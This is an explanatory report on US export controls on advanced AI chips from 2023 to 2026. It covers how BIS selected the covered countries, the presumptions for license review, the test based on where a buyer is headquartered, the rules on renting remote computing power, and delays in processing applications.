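The numerical limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b appear to have stayed the same through late 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed further controls. In December 2024 it added 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips (BIS, *New BIS License Type C71*, 2024). In January 2025 it expanded the controls on chips already covered by 3A090.a.

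In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy for reviewing some license applications for China. To qualify, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits affected how officials judged applications but did not raise the 4,800 threshold, so a chip with a TPP of 15,000 still needed a license.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, identifies Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that the January 2026 rule let officials consider for export to China. Both are far above the 2023 threshold in 3A090.a, a TPP of 4,800. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed, and so the same TPP of about 15,800. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the January 2026 limit. Nvidia's newer B200 performs 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives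 it a TPP of 36,000, seven and a half times the 2023 threshold. Like the RTX 4090, Nvidia's RTX 5090 is a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800, at about 6,700, and is not a data center product.

BIS changed the list of destinations again in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that restored the license requirement for the country groups used in 2023 and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The law firm's summary still lists advanced chips under 3A090.a and mentions no new performance threshold.

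## How the countries were chosen

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the countries for the October 2023 rule by combining three lists already in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), then exempting any country that was also on one of two lists of allies and partners. The resulting group included all six Gulf monarchies and all five Central Asian republics, but not Malaysia or Singapore, which BIS named as diversion risks three years later.

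### The selection test

From November 17, 2023, a seller needed a license to ship an H100 to any destination in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless it was also in A:5 or A:6. D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 missile technology and D:5 US arms embargoes. Being listed in D:2 (nuclear concerns) or D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) did not trigger the requirement.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the official compilation of US regulations, lists the country groups as of January 1, 2024, about six weeks after the rule took effect. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) met the test because they were in D:4 and in neither partner group (A:5 or A:6). Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam met it through D:1. Kazakhstan was also in A:4, the column for members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but A:4 gave no exemption. Israel was in D:4 and Cyprus was then in D:5, but both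 were exempt because they were also in A:6.

| Country | Group D listings | A:5 or A:6 | License for an H100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
| Egypt | D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
| Iran | D:2, D:3, D:4, D:5 | Neither | Yes |
| Iraq | D:1, D:2, D:3, D:4, D:5 | Neither | Yes |
| Israel | D:2, D:3, D:4 | A:6 | No |
| Jordan | D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
| Kuwait | D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
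| Lebanon | D:3, D:4, D:5 | Neither | Yes |
| Oman | D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
| Qatar | D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
| Syria | D:3, D:4, D:5 | Neither | Yes |
| Turkey | None | A:5 | No |
| UAE | D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
| Yemen | D:1, D:3, D:4 | Neither | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | D:1, D:3 | Neither | Yes |
| Kyrgyzstan | D:1, D:3 | Neither | Yes |
| Tajikistan | D:1, D:3 | Neither | Yes |
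| Turkmenistan | D:1, D:3 | Neither | Yes |
| Uzbekistan | D:1, D:3 | Neither | Yes |

In the January 2024 tables, 47 destinations were in D:1, D:4 or D:5. Excluding Israel and Cyprus leaves 45, and also excluding China and Macau leaves 43, which fits the usual description of "more than 40" additional countries. Sellers already needed a license to ship the chips to six of the 43 (Iran, Syria, North Korea, Russia, Belarus and Cuba), so the requirement was new for 37 countries.

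### Chipmaking equipment

On the same day, BIS released a second rule covering a different set of countries. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the equipment controls only to Macau and the countries in D:5. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in D:4 but not D:5, so the new equipment controls did not apply to them, although older controls could still require a license for some machines. No Central Asian republic was in D:5 either, and the group's only Middle Eastern members were Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria.

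The chip rule itself used this narrower list, D:5, in places. The Bureau of Industry and Security had separate controls on supercomputers and on facilities that make the most advanced chips. These had applied to China and Macau, and the bureau extended them only to the rest of D:5. A figure in the low twenties for the number of countries covered therefore probably refers to D:5, which had 23 members, including China and Cyprus.

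### What BIS wanted to prevent

BIS was concerned that chips could be diverted to China by resale through third countries, especially those with AI ties to China. It was also concerned that Chinese companies could buy chips through foreign subsidiaries or use data centers abroad. The country list suited some of these problems better than others.

The license requirement was best suited to controlling resale, because officials could now examine a sale to a Dubai trader before the chips shipped, and refuse it or set conditions.

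The same rule gave BIS a more direct way to cover foreign subsidiaries, through a license requirement based on where a buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. This requirement covered a Chinese company's office in Kuala Lumpur even though Malaysia was on none of the three lists. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated the requirement and dated it to November 17, 2023. Because the requirement applied worldwide, the country list mattered mainly for buyers that were not Chinese, such as a trader in Sharjah or an Emirati cloud company.

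The list gave officials only indirect control over rented computing power. They could question a Gulf data center operator when it bought chips, but the operator did not need permission under the country requirement each time it took on a Chinese customer. BIS evidently knew of this weakness, because it asked cloud providers and others to comment on possible further rules, including a duty to check who their customers were.

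BIS did not impose a direct control until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million in combined total processing performance (TPP). That is roughly the computing power of 760 H100s.

### The evidence in 2023

BIS said it had drawn on public reporting, comments on the earlier rule and the intelligence community. In explaining the expansion, it named no country as a diversion route and described no shipment, so readers could not tell whether the foreign subsidiaries were in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or elsewhere. The intelligence may have been more specific, but outsiders could not check it.

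The public case about the Gulf rested mostly on the opportunity for diversion. Gulf governments had money for large data centers and wanted to build AI industries, and some of their companies worked closely with Chinese firms. The best-known was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose Chinese ties later became an issue in its negotiations for chips. The UAE was also a major center for shipping and resale. BIS still referred to the risk that "illicit procurement networks" would exploit the country's transport links in its Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which relaxed controls on the UAE. The agency had stationed an export control officer there.

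All of this made the UAE a sensible place to require licenses, and the summer notice to Nvidia is a further sign that officials were concerned. But none of it is evidence that AI chips had gone from the UAE to China.

Central Asia had fewer large AI projects than the Gulf, so BIS's concern about AI ties to China applied less there. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan share borders with China, so chips could be resold overland into it, but their location is weak evidence of smuggling.

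The stronger reason for suspicion was trade with Russia. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western officials worried that traders were sending sanctioned electronics to Russia through Central Asia, particularly Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. This suggested that local intermediaries were willing to buy goods for one country and ship them to another, and that the authorities could not always stop them. A trader who could do this with ordinary electronics might also do it with AI chips.

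The Russian trade showed that Central Asia was vulnerable to reexport in general, but it was weak evidence that AI chips would reach China that way. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia, so goods cross those borders with few checks. They have no such arrangement with China. Much of the trade that worried officials was also in common electronic parts, which are cheaper and harder to trace than servers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

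It is also unclear how much weight the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave to Russia. In one passage of the rule, BIS described the concern as diversion to China and Macau. In another, it referred to activities in or with Macau or any D:5 country, a group that included Russia. The second wording is broad enough to cover a chip sent from Almaty to Moscow, but BIS did not give that as an example.

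### Lists made for other purposes

BIS cited diversion to China, then noted that the additional countries were in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 because of national security, missile proliferation or arms embargo concerns. They had not been placed there because of any finding about AI chips. Most of the relevant listings were also old. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011), a version of the tables dated November 14, 2011, already had Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar in D:4 and Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan in D:1.

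The original purpose of a D:4 listing had little to do with data centers. According to the Federal Register, the UAE's place in the group restricted exports for use in rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometers. It also prevented companies from using a common license exception to take certain drones to the UAE for display at a defense trade show.

D:1 looks like a legacy of the Cold War. In the 2024 tables, it included Mongolia, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and every former Soviet republic except Ukraine and the three Baltic states. BIS takes the D:5 list from the State Department's arms embargoes, and if the two differ, the State Department's version prevails.

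BIS did, however, choose which lists to use. If it had used only D:1 and D:5, exports to the six Gulf monarchies would not have needed a license. Adding D:4 brought in nine countries that were in neither of the other groups: the six monarchies, Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan. BIS did not explain its choice, but it may well have included D:4 to reach the Gulf, since it had already sent Nvidia a notice covering part of the Middle East.

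D:1 similarly brought in 12 countries that were in neither D:4 nor D:5. These were the five Central Asian republics, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova, Mongolia, Laos and Vietnam. If BIS was mainly concerned about one of the other countries, such as Vietnam, it might have included the Central Asian republics only because they were on the same list. The published explanation does not settle this.

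### Countries left out

If BIS had chosen countries by the risk of diversion to China, it would probably have looked for trading centers, countries with many Chinese-owned businesses and places where data centers were growing quickly. Several countries with some of these features fell outside the test it used.

Malaysia and Singapore were in none of the D groups, and Singapore would have been exempt even if it had been in one, because it was in A:6. India and Turkey were both in A:5. Turkey's omission is particularly awkward if reexports to Russia are part of the case for including Central Asia, since Western officials had similar worries about Turkish traders.

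A distributor could therefore ship H100s to a locally owned company in Kuala Lumpur without a license, as long as it did not know that the chips were going on to China. The same shipment to a locally owned company in Bishkek required a license.

BIS eventually treated part of this as a mistake, or at least as something that needed to change. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries by name, on the ground that they presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." It did not add India or Turkey. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were using data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train AI models. None of the five added countries had met the 2023 test, but the risk may have been lower then, and some of it may have arisen because the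 rule made the listed countries less convenient.

The test also covered countries where large-scale chip diversion seemed unlikely, such as Haiti, the Central African Republic and South Sudan, which were included because of arms embargoes. Sellers probably lost few sales as a result, since there was little demand for clusters of H100s there. The omissions mattered more, because a broker turned away in a covered country could try one that had been left out.

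### Arguments for and against using existing lists

The best argument for BIS's use of existing country groups is that exporters could apply the rule at once. They already used the groups to check other shipments, and their compliance software included them. Companies had complained that the 2022 controls were too complex, and BIS said the new rule was partly meant to make them clearer. Exporters could look up whether a country was in D:4 and not in A:5 or A:6, whereas a criterion such as "close AI ties to China" would have required each of them to make its own judgment.

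Using existing lists may also have saved time, because agencies did not need to agree on each country's diversion risk before acting. Legally, BIS could have acted just as quickly without them, since export control rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. In November 2026, BIS named five countries in a rule that took effect three days after it became public, although officials might have spent months agreeing on those five.

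Using a general formula also had a diplomatic advantage, because BIS could present the Gulf's inclusion as the formula's result instead of accusing Saudi Arabia or the UAE of helping China. By contrast, after BIS named Singapore directly, the Singaporean government issued a statement in 2026 defending its reputation and saying that it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). The formula did not keep the Gulf countries from being named publicly, since Nvidia gave Saudi Arabia and the UAE as examples on the day the 2023 rule came out.

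The main argument against using the lists is that they were based on concerns about missiles, weapons and national security rather than on how well a country controlled the resale of AI chips. A government could tighten its checks on chips and still remain in D:4 because of missile concerns, and there was no published standard it could meet to be removed from the chip requirement alone. A country with poor controls on resale stayed off the lists if it raised none of those concerns.

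Because the chip rule was tied to these groups, decisions made for other reasons could also change which countries it covered. If the State Department imposed an arms embargo on a country, the chip requirement would normally follow when BIS updated D:5. The requirement could also disappear if BIS moved a country out of D:4 to make defense trade easier, even if officials still wanted to review chip sales there. This problem arose with the UAE in 2026.

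The lists were a reasonable way to impose a requirement quickly, especially since BIS generally intended to approve sales to the newly added countries. But they were a poor guide to where diversion was most likely. In 2023, BIS could have kept the groups and added a few countries by name, as it did three years later.

### Changes to the groups since 2023

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and the Central Asian republics were all still in Group D in late August 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Nicaragua had joined the group and Cyprus had left it, though Cyprus's treatment under the chip rule did not change because it was already exempt.

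On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5. According to the Federal Register, the reasons included military cooperation, Emirati investment in the United States, a technology agreement signed in May 2025 and the UAE's own trade controls. Either the removal or the addition alone would have ended the country-based requirement under the 2023 test, which applied to countries in any of three D groups unless they were also in a partner group such as A:5.

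The UAE gained the status of a close partner for many other goods, but BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips by applying it to the UAE by name. It exempted Emirati government agencies, two AI companies based in the UAE, and certain US-headquartered AI companies and their Emirati subsidiaries. Other buyers in the country still needed a license for an H100. BIS also kept its controls on the less powerful 3A090.b chips for buyers it had not approved.

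The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the license requirement worldwide, but BIS said it was enforcing the requirement only for the 2023 country groups and for companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. The November 2026 rule formally withdrew the worldwide requirement. It also let the Commerce Secretary add countries to the group test after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The country groups are still the basis of the system, but they are no longer the only criterion.

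### Pax Silica

Some countries in Group D have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a declaration that describes cooperation among trusted partners. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, and Kazakhstan signed in June. Saudi Arabia had not signed as of November 2026.

A country can legally join Pax Silica while in Group D, because the declaration is not binding and does not change the export regulations. Qatar and Kazakhstan were still in Group D after signing, so sellers still needed licenses to send them H100s. The UAE left Group D about six months after joining, but BIS did not mention Pax Silica in its explanation, and the reasons it gave long predated the initiative.

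Membership in Pax Silica did not guarantee easier access to chips. Singapore was one of the seven original signatories and had long been in partner group A:6, yet BIS added it to the license requirement less than a year after it signed. US officials could regard a government as a useful partner in making chips or financing data centers and still suspect that companies in its territory were passing chips to China. Kazakhstan's position is similarly mixed, since it has joined both the US-led Pax Silica and its counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

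## Who could expect approval and who refusal

A seller needed a license to send an H100 to any country covered by the October 2023 rule, but the chance of approval depended on the destination and the buyer. Officials presumed approval for a Saudi or Kazakh company and denial for an Iraqi one. They also presumed denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary, even if the chips were for a data center in Riyadh.

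### The two presumptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a presumption of denial for shipments to Macau and to countries on the arms embargo list (Country Group D:5), which include China. It adopted a presumption of approval for the other covered countries, which were in Country Groups D:1 or D:4. However, if a buyer in one of those countries had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, BIS presumed denial.

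Under the January 2024 country tables, 22 of the 37 newly covered countries had a presumption of approval and 15 had a presumption of denial. The 22 included all six Gulf monarchies, all five Central Asian republics, Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam. The 15 included Iraq, Lebanon, Libya and Afghanistan. BIS therefore wanted to examine sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in advance but expected to allow most of them.

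BIS wrote that it would "generally" review these applications with a presumption of approval, but officials could still refuse an Emirati company if they suspected that it would pass the chips on. Buyers also could not tell from the presumption how long a decision would take.

A change in US arms embargo policy could move a country between a presumption of denial and a presumption of approval. In 2026 BIS recorded that Cambodia was no longer in D:5, following a State Department rule of November 7, 2025. The 2024 tables also listed Cambodia in D:1. If it was still there, a Cambodian company still needed a license for an H100 but could now expect approval, even if its data centers and its trade with China had not changed.

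### Changes to the policy after 2023

The April 2024 correcting rule, which BIS released on March 29 according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, affected Gulf and Central Asian buyers mainly through control list entries and license exceptions. The presumption of denial for China remained in place for almost two years after the rule.

BIS partly relaxed that presumption in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review, which starts with no presumption of approval or denial, for exports of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips to China and Macau. The chips had to be commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exporters had to meet further conditions.

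BIS described the change as a policy for exports to China and Macau, not for sales to Chinese companies in other countries. If officials applied it literally, a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s going to Shenzhen but still face a presumption of denial for the same chips going to its subsidiary in Dubai.

### Four buyers under the 2023 rule

In January 2024, a seller with an order for H100s could predict the outcome by asking four questions in order:

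1. Are the chips going to Macau or a D:5 country? If so, the seller needs a license and should expect refusal.
2. If not, does the buyer or its ultimate parent have its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country? If so, the seller needs a license wherever the chips are going and should again expect refusal.
3. If not, is the destination in D:1 or D:4, and in neither A:5 nor A:6? If so, the seller needs a license and can expect approval.
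4. If not, does the Entity List or another restriction on the buyer or the use apply? If none does, the seller can ship without a license.

Restrictions of the last kind could also block a sale that would otherwise have had a presumption of approval.

| Buyer | Question that decides the case | License for an H100? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati company in Abu Dhabi | 3: the UAE is in D:4 | Yes | Approval |
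| Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company | 2: the parent is in China | Yes | Refusal |
| US cloud company's data center in Saudi Arabia | 3: Saudi Arabia is in D:4 | Yes | Approval |
| Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia | 2: the parent is in China | Yes, if the seller knows of the parent | Refusal |

An Emirati company kept its presumption of approval even if it had Chinese customers, Chinese equipment or a Chinese minority shareholder, because the test depended only on where the company and its ultimate parent were headquartered. Officials could cite such ties as a reason to refuse a license or set conditions, but they had to argue against the presumption. Since July 2026, the license requirement has applied to the UAE by name, and BIS has exempted some Emirati buyers.

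The seller needed a license to supply the Dubai subsidiary because the UAE was in D:4, and officials presumed denial because the subsidiary's parent was in China. Incorporating the subsidiary in Dubai, hiring local staff and serving only Gulf customers would not have changed the presumption.

The American cloud company needed a license even to send its own servers to its own building in Riyadh. US ownership presumably made approval easier in 2023, but it did not remove the requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated American companies more generously in November 2026, when it added Malaysia and four other countries to the license requirement. According to BIS, the requirement for those five countries does not apply to chips destined for companies headquartered in the United States, provided certain reports are made. The same cloud company can therefore equip a data center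 in Malaysia without a license under the country requirement, but it still needs one for Saudi Arabia.

The outcome for the Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia is slightly less clear, because its license requirement came from section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which had its own review policy. Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) summarized that policy as a presumption of denial for Macau and embargoed destinations, with case-by-case review or a presumption of approval for others. Malaysia was not under embargo, which might have given the data center a chance, but BIS's introduction to the rule withheld the presumption of approval from companies in any country with Chinese headquarters or parents, and BIS had written the requirement to stop this kind of purchase.

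### The worldwide headquarters test

The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the headquarters test worldwide because it worried that companies from China and other D:5 countries would get around the controls by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their AI models there.

Outside the listed countries, the requirement applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were destined for such a company. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A seller deceived by a shell company in Kuala Lumpur might therefore have broken no rule. In Dubai, the same shell company would also have had to deceive US officials, because every H100 shipment there needed a license regardless of what the seller knew.

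The test also depended on what counted as a company's headquarters. Read literally, it did not apply to a company with Chinese founders and mostly Chinese investors if the company and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in Singapore. BIS used a stricter test elsewhere in the October 2023 rules, when it eased restrictions on Americans working for chip companies in allied countries. The employer could not be majority-owned by a company from Macau or a D:5 country, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A majority-ownership test would have been harder to avoid by moving a head office, but also harder for sellers to check.

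The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the headquarters test from section 744.23 to section 742.6. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters then asked whether the headquarters test had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered on May 31, 2026 that the test still applied, including to the less powerful 3A090.b chips and to computers containing either tier of chip.

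Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described this answer as closing an ambiguity. The answer came about a year after the announcement that had caused the confusion. BIS treated the requirement as having applied throughout, so the guidance did not excuse a company that had sold to a Chinese subsidiary in the meantime in the belief that no license was needed.

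### Chips made outside the United States

The headquarters test would have had little effect if it had applied only to chips shipped from the United States. So when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to the newly listed countries, it also applied the rule worldwide to goods for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

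According to a note to the rule, the rule applied whether such a company was the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the final user. For example, if a Taiwanese manufacturer sold a server to a Chinese trading company for delivery to a university in France, the EAR could cover the server because of the trading company. Whether the sale also needed a license depended partly on whom the chips were destined for.

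A factory making someone else's chip design may not know how the finished chip will perform, so BIS told factories to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. If a factory knew that an order from a listed country, or from a Chinese company anywhere, was for such a product, it had to assume that the product probably needed a license unless it could establish otherwise.

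According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foreign direct product rule's expanded, worldwide scope for AI chips. A Taiwanese-made chip can therefore be subject to US rules even when it is shipped to a destination that doesn't require a license, which matters if the buyer later sends it to one that does.

### Companies that assembled and tested chips

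Some companies sent chips to the listed countries just to have them mounted on boards, tested or packed for shipment. An American company might have H100s installed in servers at a plant in Vietnam and then bring the servers home. Without an exemption, the company would have needed a license under the new rule to send the chips to Vietnam, even though no customer there would use them.

BIS dealt with this through a temporary general license, which any qualifying company can use without applying. It covered integration, assembly, inspection, testing, quality assurance and distribution. The chips had to be for use outside the listed countries, by companies with neither their headquarters nor their ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The Vietnamese plant could therefore work on servers for Texas or Germany, but not for Riyadh, Almaty or a Chinese company's London office.

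Descriptions of who could run such a plant differ. BIS, in explaining the rule, excluded recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of the listed countries. Gibson Dunn described the exclusion as covering only companies from Macau and D:5 countries. A Vietnamese-owned plant in Vietnam would therefore qualify under Gibson Dunn's description but not under BIS's, while an American-owned plant there would qualify under both.

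The general license, which overrode only the country-based requirement, expired on December 31, 2025. After that, a company that had relied on it needed an individual license or another exception for the same shipments. A plant in a D:1 or D:4 country could expect approval if neither it nor its parent was headquartered in China. A plant in China, even one owned by an American company, faced a presumption of denial because China is a D:5 destination.

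License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), part of the AI Diffusion Rule, was one possible substitute for the general license. But in early 2026 exporters had reason to doubt that they could use it, because BIS was not enforcing the rule and, as Morrison Foerster noted, had left the status of parts of it unclear. BIS settled the matter in November 2026, when it kept ACM but rescinded most of the rest of the rule. ACM's name suggests that it covers some of the same work as the general license, but it is unclear whether it replaced that license for every assembly and testing plant.

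### Renting chips remotely

In all four cases above, the seller had to consider who would receive the hardware. But the 2023 rule generally let a Chinese AI developer rent H100s from the Emirati company or from the American company's data center in Saudi Arabia.

Under the headquarters test, a Chinese company faced a presumption of denial if it wanted to own a hundred H100s in Dubai, but it could rent a thousand from an Emirati company in the same city unless that company's license forbade it. Owning the chips gives the Chinese company more control, including the ability to move them to China. But a developer that only wants to train a model may care little about who owns the data center.

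In 2023, BIS requested comments on cloud services, with a deadline of December 18. Baker McKenzie reported that the request concerned the use of these services to develop AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications are built. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS acknowledged a gap in its ability to regulate the training of such models. With the customer checks BIS suggested, officials would have known who was renting the chips, but the checks alone would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting them.

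The gap was still open in June 2026, when members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quoted Gottheimer saying adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy." The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but it would not require a license for the rental.

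BIS went further in November 2026 by requiring a license to knowingly supply data centers that provide companies from Macau or D:5 countries with "significant" computing power, meaning more than 12 million in combined TPP. The rule covers both tiers of chip, and BIS called it "a logical extension of existing controls."

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS applies the threshold to the combined computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to share resources and balance work as one system. Suppose an Emirati company rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Abu Dhabi and 300 in Dubai. Each chip has a TPP of 15,824, so the sites provide about 7.9 million and 4.7 million, both below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their total of about 12.7 million exceeds it.

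A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected companies. It would then struggle to train one large model across all of them, because the chips need to exchange data quickly. Running finished models for customers is much easier to split, since each request can go to a different site.

The rule still regulates chips, not rental contracts, but BIS says a change in how the chips are used can require a license. If a data center bought its chips to serve Emirati customers and later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese customers, its owner or operator must get a license, even if it had no part in the original export.

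Data centers already serving such customers when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions," according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every few years, but less so for one that has already bought all it needs.

Officials review these applications case by case, so a Chinese company has a better chance of renting computing power in Dubai than its subsidiary there had of buying the chips under the 2023 policy. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos users see, because it did not consider them the same security threat. Operators may struggle to tell whether a customer is using rented chips only for that purpose.

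Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. His statement gave no figures for how much computing power Chinese companies had rented. The legal status of those earlier arrangements is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the rule about past data center projects with Chinese remote customers "significant but contestable." An operator that rented out chips believing no license was required may therefore have to defend that view to BIS.

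## How applications were processed and why they were delayed

Applications were reviewed under a presumption of approval, so a buyer in Riyadh or Almaty could expect a license but could not predict when it would come. US regulations gave the government 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. In the spring of 2024, officials left some applications for large shipments to the Gulf unanswered while they worked out a policy on AI development in the region. A wider backlog followed in 2025, when BIS paused much of its licensing and began to lose experienced staff.

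### From filing to decision

The exporter, not the foreign buyer, usually applies for the license. Nvidia, or a server maker supplying a Gulf data center, files online through SNAP-R, a system run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The application names the purchaser, any intermediaries, the company receiving the goods and the final user, and gives the chips' control list entry, quantity, price and intended use. In the October 2023 rule, BIS estimated that the form takes 29.4 minutes, but a company can spend far longer investigating its customer.

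BIS then screens applications against internal watch lists and refers them to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The departments can choose not to review certain kinds of application. Each department that reviews an application independently recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without action. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton issued in 1995, gives a department 30 days to respond and treats one that misses the deadline as having no objection.

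Officials can also inspect the buyer in person before deciding on an application, but they rarely do. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 1,840 checks on foreign users in 73 countries, of which only 54 took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, so it must have decided nearly all of them using documents and intelligence.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body whose chair decides it. A department that objects can appeal to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.

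Officials told GAO that their departments had sometimes started a dispute by recommending denial, because BIS would then have to share more information with everyone involved. BIS works on applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments use a classified one. Its background reports on foreign buyers are on a separate classified website that few outside reviewers can open, and Energy Department officials did not always know that a report existed. An application could therefore spend weeks in the dispute process even when nobody really opposed it.

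The departments also argued about license conditions. Defense Department officials identified seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed to. BIS replied that it had ultimately imposed conditions on two of them, and that in the other five it had removed only conditions that repeated the exporter's assurances or did not apply to the sale. GAO did not link the seven licenses to AI chips or the Gulf. But conditions mattered a great deal for Gulf sales, because officials expected to approve most of those sales and had few other ways to control what happened in a data center after the chips arrived.

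### How an application can wait without a refusal

An application can take more than 90 days without exceeding the limit, because the EAR exclude some periods from the count, including the time officials spend on pre-license checks or on obtaining assurances from the buyer's government. Talks with the Emirati or Saudi government about safeguards could therefore pause the count, at least if officials treated them as a request for such assurances.

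BIS can also return an application without action. This closes the case without a refusal, and the exporter has to apply again if it still wants to make the sale.

An exporter does not receive a license automatically if the government misses the deadline. Under the notification procedure for less powerful chips, the seller can look up an answer in a BIS tracking system on the 25th day, but a company waiting for a license to ship H100s has no such date. It can appeal a denial to the under secretary who runs BIS, but it has no decision to appeal while the application is pending.

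A long wait for a license decision can be worse for a supplier than a refusal. The supplier may have to hold production capacity or finished servers for an order it cannot ship, and its customer cannot tell whether to wait or buy something else.

### BIS's forecasts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the October 2023 rule to create little work. It forecast 200 more license applications a year and 3,000 notifications under the new exception for less powerful chips. Sales to Emirati or Kazakh companies required no notification, so the 3,000 would not have included them. BIS did not break down the 200 applications by country.

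BIS also left its overall estimate of license applications unchanged. A year earlier, it had predicted that the October 2022 controls would produce 1,700 applications a year, but it had received fewer. It concluded that the existing estimate had room for the extra 200 applications, though it did not disclose how many it had received.

BIS processed 37,943 applications of all kinds in 2023, according to GAO. Another 200 would have increased that total by about half a percent, or less than two working days of processing at that year's pace.

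BIS made the forecast to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to estimate how much time the public will spend on their forms. At 29.4 minutes each, 200 applications would take 98 hours. That is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to fill in the forms, but it does not include the time officials in four departments would need to decide whether a foreign company should have one of the world's largest AI data centers.

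The same method produced an odd result in BIS's July 2026 rule easing controls on the UAE. In the Federal Register, BIS forecast about 50 fewer applications a year across all the goods affected, not just chips. It estimated that this would save 25 hours and $950, which is far less than the price of a single AI server.

### Why a few large orders can strain the system

Statistics based on the number of license applications give small orders the same weight as large ones. If 100 universities each applied to BIS for eight H100s and one Gulf cloud company applied for 50,000, the universities would account for 100 of the 101 applications but only 800 of the 50,800 chips. The cloud company's order would have far more effect on where the world's computing power is located.

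Officials can handle many small orders, such as those from universities, by precedent. For a large order from a cloud company, they have to ask who will run the data center, who can enter it, which customers will rent the chips and whether the operator could move them. The Defense and Commerce Departments may want different safeguards, and senior officials may want to settle the matter with the buyer's government first. Hiring more licensing officers would help with the university applications but might do little for the cloud company's.

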